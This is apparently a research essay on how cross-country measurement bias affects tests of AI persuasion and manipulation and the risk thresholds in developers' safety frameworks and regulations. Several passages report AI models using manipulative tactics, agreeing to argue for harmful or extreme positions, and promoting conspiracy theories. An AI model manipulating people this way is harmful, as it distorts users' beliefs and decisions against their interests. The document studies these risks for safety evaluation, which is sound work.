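People who agree only to be polite should agree less often when correct answers are rewarded. In 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Switzerland and found that participants gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time. When correct answers earned money, the figure fell to 25%, so most of the conformity remained.

Participants in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues could donate as little as a tenth of their bonus, which was 30 cents in the US and ₹18 in India, and still count as donors. The researchers also led them to believe that local civic non-profits were partners in the study. Someone who wanted to help the researchers therefore had a reason to sign and donate, whatever they thought of the policy. Comparing the amounts people gave would be more informative than counting donors.

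Akbulut and colleagues asked people who agreed to sign the petition whether they felt strongly enough to write a short statement of support, which takes more effort than signing. They don't report how many people wrote one in each country. If many people in a country signed but few wrote statements, that would suggest politeness more than conviction, but writing is also harder for people using a second language.

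A delayed follow-up in a seemingly unrelated survey would give people less reason to be polite. But real persuasion can fade too, so a weaker effect would not prove that the first answers were only polite. A lasting effect would not be conclusive either, because people may just want to be consistent with their earlier answer, and Cialdini's results suggest that this wish is stronger in some countries than in others. Akbulut and colleagues measured all their outcomes straight after the conversation or the cards.

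### More commitment, less strengthening of belief

In health and public policy, Indian participants made more commitments than British and American ones but strengthened their beliefs less often. Deference may have affected what they did without affecting what they thought. They may have followed the AI's advice because it seemed knowledgeable, much as Milgram's participants followed instructions they disliked. A regulator worried about harm would still count that as susceptibility.

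Participants could have made the same commitments out of courtesy towards the researchers, without any influence from the AI. Courtesy towards the AI is a weaker explanation, because it should have raised ratings too, and so led to more strengthening of beliefs, not less. However, ratings may have had little room to rise. If Indian participants chose 0 or 100 more often at the start, fewer of them could report becoming surer, whatever they really thought.

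These explanations predict different results, and more than one could be true:

| Explanation | What the Indian data should show |
|---|---|
| People acted on the AI's advice | Many more commitments after the AI than after the cards |
| People wanted to help the researchers | Many commitments after the cards too, often of small amounts |
| Ratings had little room to rise | Many starting ratings at or near 0 or 100 |

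In the published health results, people in the three countries combined made about as many commitments after reading the cards as after talking to the AI. If Indian participants committed more because they deferred to the AI, they should have raised the AI's combined effect. The result therefore slightly favours explanations that also apply to the cards. But Indians made up only about a quarter of all participants, so a moderate effect in India could easily go unnoticed in the combined results.

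Recruitment may have differed too. Akbulut and colleagues thank one person for helping with data collection in the US and UK, and 15 for helping in India. If any of those 15 dealt with participants directly, the Indian participants would have had more reason to be obliging.

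## The dispute over whether invariance is needed for comparison

The multi-country chatbot studies did not test for invariance, and some methodologists would say this matters little. Since 2021, critics have argued that survey researchers take a failed test far too seriously. Defenders of the tests reply that badly biased scores can pass the critics' alternative. Most of the argument concerns surveys of values and trust, which involve no random assignment, so it applies only partly to experiments on manipulation.

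### Answers near the end of a scale

The political scientist Christian Welzel and three colleagues opened the dispute in 2021 by arguing that invariance tests can find non-invariance even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. This can happen when countries have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. If the scale stops at 100, answers bunch together as a country's average approaches 100, which leaves them less room to vary. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restated the argument in *Against the Mainstream*.

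Suppose the answers to two questions rise by 20 points per unit of attitude until they reach 100. Someone with an attitude of zero answers 50 to the first question and 70 to the second. Attitudes have a standard deviation of 1 in both countries, but average 0 in country A and 1 in country B. Fitting a straight line to the answers gives these loadings:

| | First question | Second question | Second ÷ first |
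|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 19.8 | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Country B | 18.7 | 13.8 | 0.74 |

The second question seems to work differently in country B, although people in both countries follow the same rule. Outcomes in chatbot experiments can show the same false difference because they often lie near an end of the scale, as donations did in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) replies that suitable models already exist. A factor model for ordered categories assumes only that each answer covers a range of the underlying attitude, with the top answer covering everything above some point. Under this model, the loading doesn't fall just because many people choose the top answer. This would fix the problem in the example above, and a similar model suits yes-or-no outcomes such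 as whether someone donates.

### Whether predicted links can validate a score

Welzel and colleagues would rather judge a measure by its nomological validity, meaning whether it predicts what theory says it should. Their example is an index of "emancipative values", such as support for personal freedom and equality, which they say predicts other variables well across cultures despite failing invariance tests. An equivalent check for manipulation would be whether countries where chatbots change more minds also lose more money to fraud.

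Meuleman and colleagues object that this check is circular, because a correlation across countries means little unless the scores are already comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel and colleagues that relying narrowly on factor analysis can mislead. But in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, they use simulations and survey data to show that the expected correlations can also appear in biased data.

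The two sides also disagree about what counts as bias. One World Values Survey item asks whether respondents accept homosexuality, and an overwhelming majority of Libyans say they do not. Libya criminalises same-sex relationships, so Fischer and colleagues suspect that some respondents are unwilling to endorse something illegal. Welzel and colleagues see the law as part of the culture the item is meant to capture.

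The same disagreement could arise over a country where people rarely sign political petitions because they fear trouble with the police. That fear would bias the results if a researcher used signatures to estimate how many people changed their minds, but not if the researcher only wanted to know how many people signed.

### Averaging over items that disagree

In 2023, the statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued that invariance isn't necessary for a valid comparison. When invariance fails, the gap between two countries depends on the item. In their view, the countries can still have an average gap, just as a drug can have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others.

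In the earlier example, people in B are no more convinced than people in A, but they sign petitions more readily (by 0.6 in log odds) and donate more readily (by 0.8). The average gap over the three outcomes is 0.47. Using the median outcome would give 0.6, and using only the belief measure would give 0. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that we can't tell from the data which is right, because each method defines the comparison differently.

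They particularly dislike partial invariance when there are more than two countries. If researchers free different items in different countries, comparing Poland with Germany may rely on different questions than comparing Poland with Austria. They would keep the same items in every comparison and remove one only if there were a substantive reason to think its bias was unrelated to the concept.

This works best when the set of items is fixed, as in an established questionnaire. Research on manipulation has no standard set of outcomes, so another team might have measured votes or purchases. Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest treating disagreement between items as an extra source of uncertainty. If the three outcomes in the example are a random sample of those that researchers might have chosen, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −0.6 to 1.5, even with unlimited participants. Averaging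 is legitimate here, but it can't establish which country is more susceptible, because the interval includes zero.

### Selecting individuals and describing societies

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano, Napier and Jost, 2025) traces strict invariance standards to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals. Psychologists used intelligence tests to choose students, employees and soldiers, and some used the results to claim that certain races were inferior. An applicant shouldn't lose a place because a question favours another group, so test designers had good reason to remove cultural influences. But someone comparing societies may want to study those influences.

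Kusano and colleagues' evidence comes from 30 countries' responses to the General System Justification Scale, which has eight items about how fair and legitimate people find their society. The scale failed the invariance tests, and alignment showed that 52% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries. Alignment also shrank the standard deviation of the country averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved the averages for Türkiye, Serbia and Greece slightly above India's. The unadjusted averages correlated at 0.60 with World Bank indicators of good government, a higher correlation than the aligned scores had. Kusano and colleagues conclude that alignment removed real differences.

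That is a fair warning about this dataset but weaker evidence against the alignment method in general, because the method assumes that most loadings and intercepts are equal across groups, and here most were not.

The study also bears on the argument about the ends of the scale. Kusano and colleagues used an estimator designed for ordered categories, the remedy that Meuleman and colleagues recommend, but the model still fitted badly in the six countries where answers varied least. The only group of countries to pass the scalar test was Britain, the United States, New Zealand, Denmark, Italy and Russia, where answers varied more. But three of those countries are English-speaking and the scale was developed for Americans, so familiarity with its ideas may have helped too.

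India was an outlier, with high scores despite weak government indicators. Kusano and colleagues leave the reason to future research, but a habit of agreeing with statements could explain it. That habit would raise scores on six of the items but not on the two reverse-worded ones, and leaving India out made little difference to the results for those two. If so, checking the scores against outside data showed that India's were unusual but did not identify the bias behind them.

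In their reply, *The Mismeasure of Comparability*, Sterner and Goretzko (2026) agree that failing the tests should not automatically rule out a comparison. But they simulated a similar survey and found that unequal intercepts can weaken, inflate or hide a correlation with an outside index, depending on the direction of the bias. Kusano and colleagues had adjusted for each country's average age and share of women, but Sterner and Goretzko argue that adjusting total scores in this way doesn't correct the bias in individual items.

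The same could happen with manipulation scores. Suppose countries' true susceptibility has a correlation of 0.50 with their fraud losses, and courtesy adds a bias to the scores that is half as variable as true susceptibility:

| Courtesy bias | Correlation of the scores with fraud losses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to fraud losses | 0.45 |
| Rises in step with fraud losses | 0.76 |
| Falls in step with fraud losses | 0.00 |

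A researcher who picked the measure with the highest correlation would pick a biased one.

### Simple averages in half a million interviews

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examines how much the choice of method changes the results. He used 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, which measured trust in other people and trust in political institutions with three questions each, answered from 0 to 10. Scalar invariance failed across countries, but in every round the simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with the aligned scores.

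The agreement was less reliable over time. For political trust within individual countries, the correlation between the two methods fell to 0.90 in the UK and 0.79 in Belgium. Simple averages also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when judged against the aligned scores. Bratt therefore recommends simple averages only for describing groups, and still wants researchers to run the invariance tests.

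Bratt also found a case where the tests missed a known problem. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust dropped in those countries but not in the others, and it recovered when the interviewers returned. Yet alignment flagged only 18.3% of the loadings and intercepts for political trust in that round, compared with 27.1% in the round before and 23.0% in the round after. The new format had probably lowered all the answers together, a bias that invariance tests can't detect and simple averages don't correct. Bratt could see it because he had data from other years and knew which countries had changed their method.

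Welzel and colleagues have argued that averaging over many people removes most measurement error. Averaging does remove the effect of careless answers, but if everyone in a country is polite to the chatbot, a larger sample makes the country's average more precise without removing the bias that politeness causes.

Bratt's correlations are also high partly because trust varies so much across Europe. A correlation of 0.995 means that the two methods disagree by only about a tenth as much as countries differ. A chatbot's effect may vary much less between countries. If the true effect had a standard deviation of 2 points across countries, and measurement faults unrelated to it added error with the same standard deviation, the correlation between measured and true effects would be only 0.71.

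*Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* reports that unequal intercepts substantially distort the difference between two groups' averages, while unequal loadings have only small effects. Subtracting a control group's average removes the intercepts, though unequal loadings still distort the resulting estimate of an AI's effect. Simple averages of several ratings are therefore easier to defend for comparing that effect across groups than for comparing the ratings themselves.

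### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

A survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues shows how much these choices can change a published result. They asked 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions how far they trusted scientists. Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. The scale has 12 items in four factors: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. It passed the metric test, with a CFI drop of 0.006, but failed the scalar test, with a further drop of 0.029.

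Yang and Ma then tried alignment, but in their main analysis it gave acceptable results only for benevolence and openness, so they dropped the other two factors. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.971 with the original, yet 62 of the 68 countries changed position. To find out why, they also ranked the countries on the two remaining factors without aligning them:

| Change to the score | Rank correlation | Countries that moved | Median move | Largest move |
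|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors dropped, no alignment | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Two factors dropped, the rest aligned | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Alignment alone, on the two remaining factors | 0.995 | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |

Most of the movement therefore came from dropping half the items. The figure of 62 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because countries with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. Still, a country's move of 15 places would matter to anyone writing about it.

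The original study also found that people with more populist attitudes to science, who tend to prefer common sense to scientific expertise, trusted scientists slightly less. The standardised coefficient was −0.032 with the full scale, 0.002 with the two remaining factors and 0.001 after aligning them, so alignment contributed almost nothing to the change. The link must have come mainly from the items on competence and integrity, and it is plausible that populists doubt scientists' competence more than their goodwill.

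It is also uncertain whether the link disappears. In another version of the analysis, which fitted the factor model without the survey weights, alignment also worked for competence. The link with populism was then negative and significant, but only when the final regression used weights.

These results support Robitzsch and Lüdtke's warning that removing items can change what a scale measures. This could easily happen in a manipulation study. If researchers dropped donations because they failed an invariance test, the remaining score might be easier to compare between countries, but it would no longer measure whether people lost money.

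### Outside evidence for manipulation scores

Fraud losses are an imperfect check on country scores. They are a real harm that often involves manipulation, but reported losses also depend on how many scams reach people, how much money people have and whether victims tell the police. If one country's reported losses are half another's, its people may be harder to deceive or just less likely to report fraud. Most fraud statistics also provide little evidence of what a chatbot can do in a single conversation.

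There are also too few countries so far for a check against national statistics. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs many countries, because two countries such as Japan and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences matter. A correlation of 0.36 is statistically significant with 30 countries, but it has to reach 0.88 with five and 0.997 with three, the number in each of the two large persuasion studies.

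Observed behaviour within each country is more promising, because it can be compared across thousands of people instead of a handful of national averages. Researchers could record how far a conversation moved each person's rating, then observe what they did a month later, such as buying the recommended product. If a ten-point shift predicted the same increase in purchases in India and Britain, that would be some evidence that it means the same in both. The objection by Meuleman and colleagues still applies, since buying a product may also mean different things in the two countries. People who were already thinking of buying it might also report larger shifts, so a control group would be necessary.

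For some purposes, researchers could measure the behaviour instead of the rating. They could give participants money to spend, randomly assign some of them to an AI that recommends the worse of two deals, and record how much more those people lose than a control group. They could express the loss in hours of typical local earnings and refund it afterwards. This would directly measure how much money an AI can make people lose, without assuming that any attitude lies behind the choice. It wouldn't show how far the same AI could shift political beliefs.

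### Safety decisions

Like the selection of individuals, a pass-or-fail decision about an AI model has a cut-off and serious consequences. Bratt's near-perfect correlations would offer little reassurance here, because a bias too small to change the ranking of countries can still move a score across the cut-off. A measure that understates an AI's effect could also leave a whole population exposed to manipulation, whereas an unfair exam harms an applicant.

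But the fairness argument for removing cultural differences doesn't apply to safety testing, because the decision is about a model and the participants aren't competing for anything. If a norm of deferring to experts makes a chatbot more persuasive in one country, a safety test should detect that. Kusano and colleagues are right that such differences can be part of what researchers want to measure. The test should still exclude polite agreement that changes nobody's mind, and a correlation with fraud losses can't distinguish that from real persuasion. Safety testing therefore needs to be as strict as selection, but about a narrower set of faults.

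A company might also want to select individuals in the literal sense, for example by using a susceptibility questionnaire to decide which users get extra protection. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, proves that scalar invariance is not enough for this. Two people with the same total score can have different expected levels of the trait if their groups differ in average level or if the test is more reliable in one group. When reliability is equal, the difference is:

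(difference between the group averages) × (1 − reliability)

If people in B are on average half a standard deviation more susceptible than people in A, and the reliability is 0.7, someone from B is expected to be 0.15 standard deviations more susceptible than someone from A with the same score. This is because a less reliable score is weaker evidence of a person's true level, so the estimate depends more on the group average. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 would reduce the difference to 0.05.

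The dispute matters least when a developer compares two models within one country. If participants are randomly assigned to the models and answer the same questions, the same answering habits affect both models' results. Courtesy could still bias the comparison, for instance if people are more reluctant to contradict the friendlier chatbot.

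## What unequal measures mean for a single worldwide risk threshold

Setting a risk threshold requires a judgement about how much influence on people is too much, whereas comparing two models only requires finding out which one influences people more. Developers usually release a model in many countries at once. If the measure is less sensitive in one country, a model can pass there and fail in another even though it affects people equally in both.

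### Existing thresholds

Google has the most specific published threshold for manipulation, which it added to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably cause harm on a severe scale beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially" or name a population, and it calls the level exploratory.

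Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches that level. It has not published the alert threshold for manipulation, but Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's results did not come near it. Although the participants all lived in the UK, the company used the result to help decide on a worldwide release.

Google has published more detail for some models than for others. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only briefly summarized the safety tests, as the blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, including a section on testing by outside groups.

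Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The baseline is the decision a person would otherwise have made, and the ban applies only if they decide differently. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, so the team designed its outcomes to fall short of "significant harm". A pre-release experiment can therefore provide only indirect evidence that a system would break this law.

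The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable levels of risk and allow a safety margin, but they choose the levels themselves.

Other laboratories treat manipulation differently. OpenAI's 2023 framework compared the company's models with human persuaders, and reserved the highest risk level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven major risks.

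China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025. The rules would forbid providers from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. They would also require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

| Rule | Number | Baseline | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's critical capability level | None | A world without generative AI | None |
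| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | The decision the person would otherwise have made | Any person or group |
| EU Code of Practice | None, but companies must set measurable levels | None in its description of the risk | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework (persuasion since dropped) | None | Human persuaders | Almost anyone, at the highest level |
| China's 2025 draft rules | Number of users | None | Users in mainland China |

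The only numbers here are China's, and they measure the size of a service, not its influence on people. The examples below therefore use an invented numerical threshold to show how unequal measures would affect it.

### The same effect on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer must act if its AI moves ratings by 7 points or more. In the two-country example used to explain invariance tests, a chatbot shifts attitudes by 0.8 standard deviations in both countries. The measured effect is 8 points in country A and 5.6 in country B, where the rating scale is less sensitive. The developer must act in A but not in B.

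Seven points correspond to a shift of 0.7 standard deviations in A and 1.0 in B. An AI would therefore have to be 43% more persuasive in B than in A before the developer had to act, so a fault in the questionnaire would leave people in B with less protection.

Averaging the two countries doesn't solve the problem. With equal samples, the average is 6.8 points, so the developer would not have to act in either country. With other samples, the verdict can change:

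| Share of participants from A | Average effect in points | Action required? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.2 | No |
| 50% | 6.8 | No |
| 60% | 7.04 | Yes |
| 75% | 7.4 | Yes |

The result crosses the threshold when A's share of participants reaches about 58%. A developer could avoid crossing it by recruiting more people in B, perhaps simply because participants cost less there.

An average can also hide a real difference between countries. Suppose the measure works perfectly and an AI moves ratings by 5 points in Britain and the United States and 10 in India. If 27% of participants are Indian, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the average is 6.4 points and the AI passes. If each country counted in proportion to its population, India's share would be nearly 80% and the average 8.9. Weighting by each country's number of users would make more sense than either, but any average lets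 resistance in one country offset harm in another.

The choice of topic matters in the same way. In the UK test of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recorded two actions, donations and petition signatures, which match the public policy task in the later experiments. In those experiments, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 1.46 in public policy and 4.76 in finance. If the alert threshold were an odds ratio of 3, the same model would pass on policy and fail on finance. King writes that success in one domain does not predict success in another, and Google DeepMind now tests several domains. There is a similar reason to test in several countries.

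### Local comparisons and national thresholds

Measuring the AI's effect against a local control group removes some differences in how people answer. But the 8 and 5.6 points in the example were already measured this way, so a developer would need another method to correct for the differences that remain.

One option is to compare the AI with local human persuaders. If humans shift attitudes by 0.5 in both countries, their measured effects are 5 points in A and 3.5 in B. The AI is then 1.6 times as effective as a human in both countries, so it would exceed a threshold of 1.5 times in both.

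However, this could clear an AI in the places where people are easiest to sway. Suppose that in country C, humans shift attitudes by 1.2 and the AI by 1.6. The AI moves people there twice as far as in A or B, but it passes because it is only 1.33 times as effective as a human.

Another option is to give each country its own threshold. A threshold of 4.9 points in B would correspond to the same shift in attitudes as 7 points in A. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues favour rules that adapt to culture over universal restrictions. National thresholds would also let governments account for local risks, such as a close election.

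Nobody knows the right conversion in advance. If researchers could establish only that B's scale was between 55% and 85% as sensitive as A's, the equivalent threshold would lie between about 3.9 and 6.0 points, so the measured effect of 5.6 could be above or below it.

Politics could also distort national thresholds. A government might set a low one to keep out foreign chatbots or a high one to attract their developers. And a regulator who adjusted the threshold for how much people in the country usually respond to advertising would give the most easily influenced population the weakest protection. Adjusting for a less sensitive scale, by contrast, makes protection more equal.

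### Using the most affected country

A developer could instead apply the threshold to whichever tested country shows the largest effect. If the AI crossed the threshold there, the developer would have to add safeguards everywhere. This prevents an average from hiding a breach, and it would give the right result in the example, because the 8-point effect in A would trigger safeguards that also protect people in B.

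But the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose the true effect is 5 points everywhere and each country's estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of countries:

| Countries tested | Chance that at least one estimate exceeds 7 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 62% |

This would discourage developers from testing widely. They could reduce the problem by repeating the experiment in the country with the highest result. A second experiment with four times as many people would wrongly confirm a breach of the threshold less than 1% of the time.

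Repeating the experiment wouldn't help if the high result came from a measurement fault. People who agree with a chatbot out of courtesy would probably do so again, and their country's result could set the limit for the rest of the world even though the AI had not changed many minds there.

Singling out a country could also stigmatize its people. Newspapers could report that they were the most gullible in the world, and fraudsters might target them. The claim would be misleading even if the average difference were real. Suppose an AI moves people by 10 points on average in one country and 7 in another, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points in both. A randomly chosen person from the first country would move further than one from the second only about 54% of the time.

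It seems better to publish the country results, with their margins of error and the spread of individual responses, and to make clear that the verdict is about the AI. Keeping the results secret would avoid the headlines, but it would also prevent other researchers from finding faults in the measure.

### A threshold on tactics

Regulators could set a limit on what a model does instead of on how people react. They might require a model to use manipulative tactics in fewer than 1% of its replies, or to refuse to argue for harmful positions. Such tests are cheap because they don't need human participants. They also avoid the need to compare the susceptibility of different populations.

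Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring tactics because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release. The researchers also consider a manipulative attempt harmful even if it fails, because it disregards the person's ability to reason. But Google's threshold concerns harmful outcomes, so a limit on tactics would serve a partly different purpose.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* suggests that rules of this kind can work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, but it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to provide only accurate information. People who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative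 and collaborative than people who heard it argue against one did, so user complaints would be a poor substitute for checking the AI's claims.

A test by the research group FAR.AI measures how often models agree to persuade. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases where the topic was unambiguously harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that the rate had fallen to nearly zero for the newer models GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini had become worse. A regulator could set a limit on this rate without running an experiment in any country.

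The main objection to a limit on tactics is that tactics are only weakly related to outcomes. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not find that it influenced people more. A limit on tactics might therefore have stopped the newer model and allowed the older one. It could also miss a model that misleads people by selecting true facts, without using emotional pressure.

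A limit on tactics also requires comparisons between languages, because a model could manipulate people more before reaching the limit in a language where the automated judge misses more tactics. But checking the judge in each language is much easier than finding out whether a seven-point shift means the same thing in two countries.

### Shared tasks and wider margins

Developers could also use a benchmark task in every country, alongside local ones, to put the results on one scale.

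In the two-country example, the score for campaign actions could serve as the benchmark, since the AI raises it by 3.2 points in both countries. In A, this increase is 0.4 times the effect on the rating, so a threshold of 7 rating points corresponds to 2.8 action points. The AI's effect exceeds 2.8 points in both countries, so the developer must act in both.

This works only if the shared task is equally sensitive everywhere. If the action score were also 30% less sensitive in B, the AI would score only 2.24 there and pass. A shared task therefore needs its own invariance tests.

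A simpler approach is to lower the single threshold for all countries to allow for bias. If a scale might be as much as 30% less sensitive than A's, the developer would act at 4.9 points instead of 7, without needing to know which scale is faulty. Google DeepMind already uses a similar safety margin. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it treats the model as if it has. It did this for chemical and biological risks with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and later analysis showed that the model was below the level.

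With a wider margin, some harmless models will fail. In A, where the scale works as intended, the developer would have to act on a shift of 0.49 standard deviations instead of 0.7. The margin also has to allow for sampling error. If the standard error is 1 point, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying below the threshold would need a measured effect of no more than about 3.3 points.

The 30% figure also needs some evidence. If researchers had never compared the scales, the true figure could be 10% or 60%, and choosing a margin would be guesswork. It would be sensible to estimate the bias with shared tasks and then set a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

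### Countries outside the test

None of these methods helps people in a country where nobody has tested the AI, unless the developer makes some allowance for them. Readers can easily take a report that a model "did not reach the level" as a statement about the whole world, even if all the participants lived in the UK.

Suppose an AI's true effect averages 5 points across countries, with a standard deviation of 2. It would then exceed a 7-point threshold in about 16% of countries, or roughly 30 of them. A developer who picked three countries at random and measured the effect perfectly would have a 60% chance of finding no breach. The developer would need to test 18 countries to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the effect exceeds the threshold.

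Testing in 18 countries is affordable for a large developer. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,600 people per country, or nearly 29,000 in total. At $10 per person, that costs about $290,000. Translation, local task design and ethical approval would add to the cost, and the delay might matter more to the company than the money.

Developers wouldn't have to repeat all of this for every model. How people use a rating scale should change slowly, so one large study could estimate the differences between countries, and developers could then test later models in only a few of them. But the AI's skill in each language can change with every release, so those few countries would need to together cover several languages, including some in which earlier models did badly.

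For the remaining countries, a developer could estimate a range of effects from the ones it had tested. In the example, 5% of countries have an effect above 8.3 points. Since that is higher than the threshold, the developer can't rule out a breach in an untested country. It could then monitor use there more closely or release the model gradually.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

The amount of evidence of comparability needed for a threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. If a test misses a breach, millions of people may talk to a manipulative AI before anyone notices. If it raises a false alarm, the developer spends time on further analysis and may add unnecessary safeguards.

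A missed breach is usually worse, but the difference is smaller than it would be for biological weapons. Google expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself, and gives these as reasons not to recommend its strictest security for such models. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy. But a correction after an election comes too late, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

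Besides causing delay, false alarms can prompt safeguards that make a model less persuasive, which could make it worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Frequent false alarms might also weaken the threshold, because Google allows itself to change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

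If a missed breach is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of a breach is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). For example, if a missed breach is nine times as bad, the developer should act when the probability is above 10%.

Suppose the measured effect in B is 5.6 points with a standard error of 1 point, and there was no reason beforehand to expect a large or small effect. If the scale is known to be as sensitive in B as in A, there is about an 8% chance that the true effect is over the threshold, and the developer need not act. If the scale is equally likely to be as sensitive as in A or only 70% as sensitive, the chance rises to about 42%. The developer should then act, or find out how sensitive the scale is in B.

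How similar the scales must be also depends on how close the result is to the threshold. Leaving out sampling error, this is how sensitive B's scale must be, relative to A's, for a pass to be correct:

| Measured effect in B | Minimum sensitivity compared with A |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 4 points | 57% |
| 5.6 points | 80% |
| 6.5 points | 93% |

If an AI moves ratings by only 2 points in B, its effect could exceed the threshold only if the scale there were less than a third as sensitive as A's, and even a rough check could rule that out. If it moves ratings by 6.5 points, a difference in loadings of less than 10% could change whether the effect exceeds the threshold, and few studies could measure the loadings that precisely. Intercepts would matter too if the threshold applied to belief flips, signatures or donations instead of average ratings.

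Developers should look first for faults that make an AI seem weaker than it is, because a missed breach does more harm than a false alarm and nobody has a reason to check a model that passes. These faults include an insensitive scale, unusually convincing cards in the control group and ratings that are already close to the end of the scale. Courtesy towards the AI makes it seem stronger than it is and may cause a false alarm, but that would at least lead someone to examine the result.
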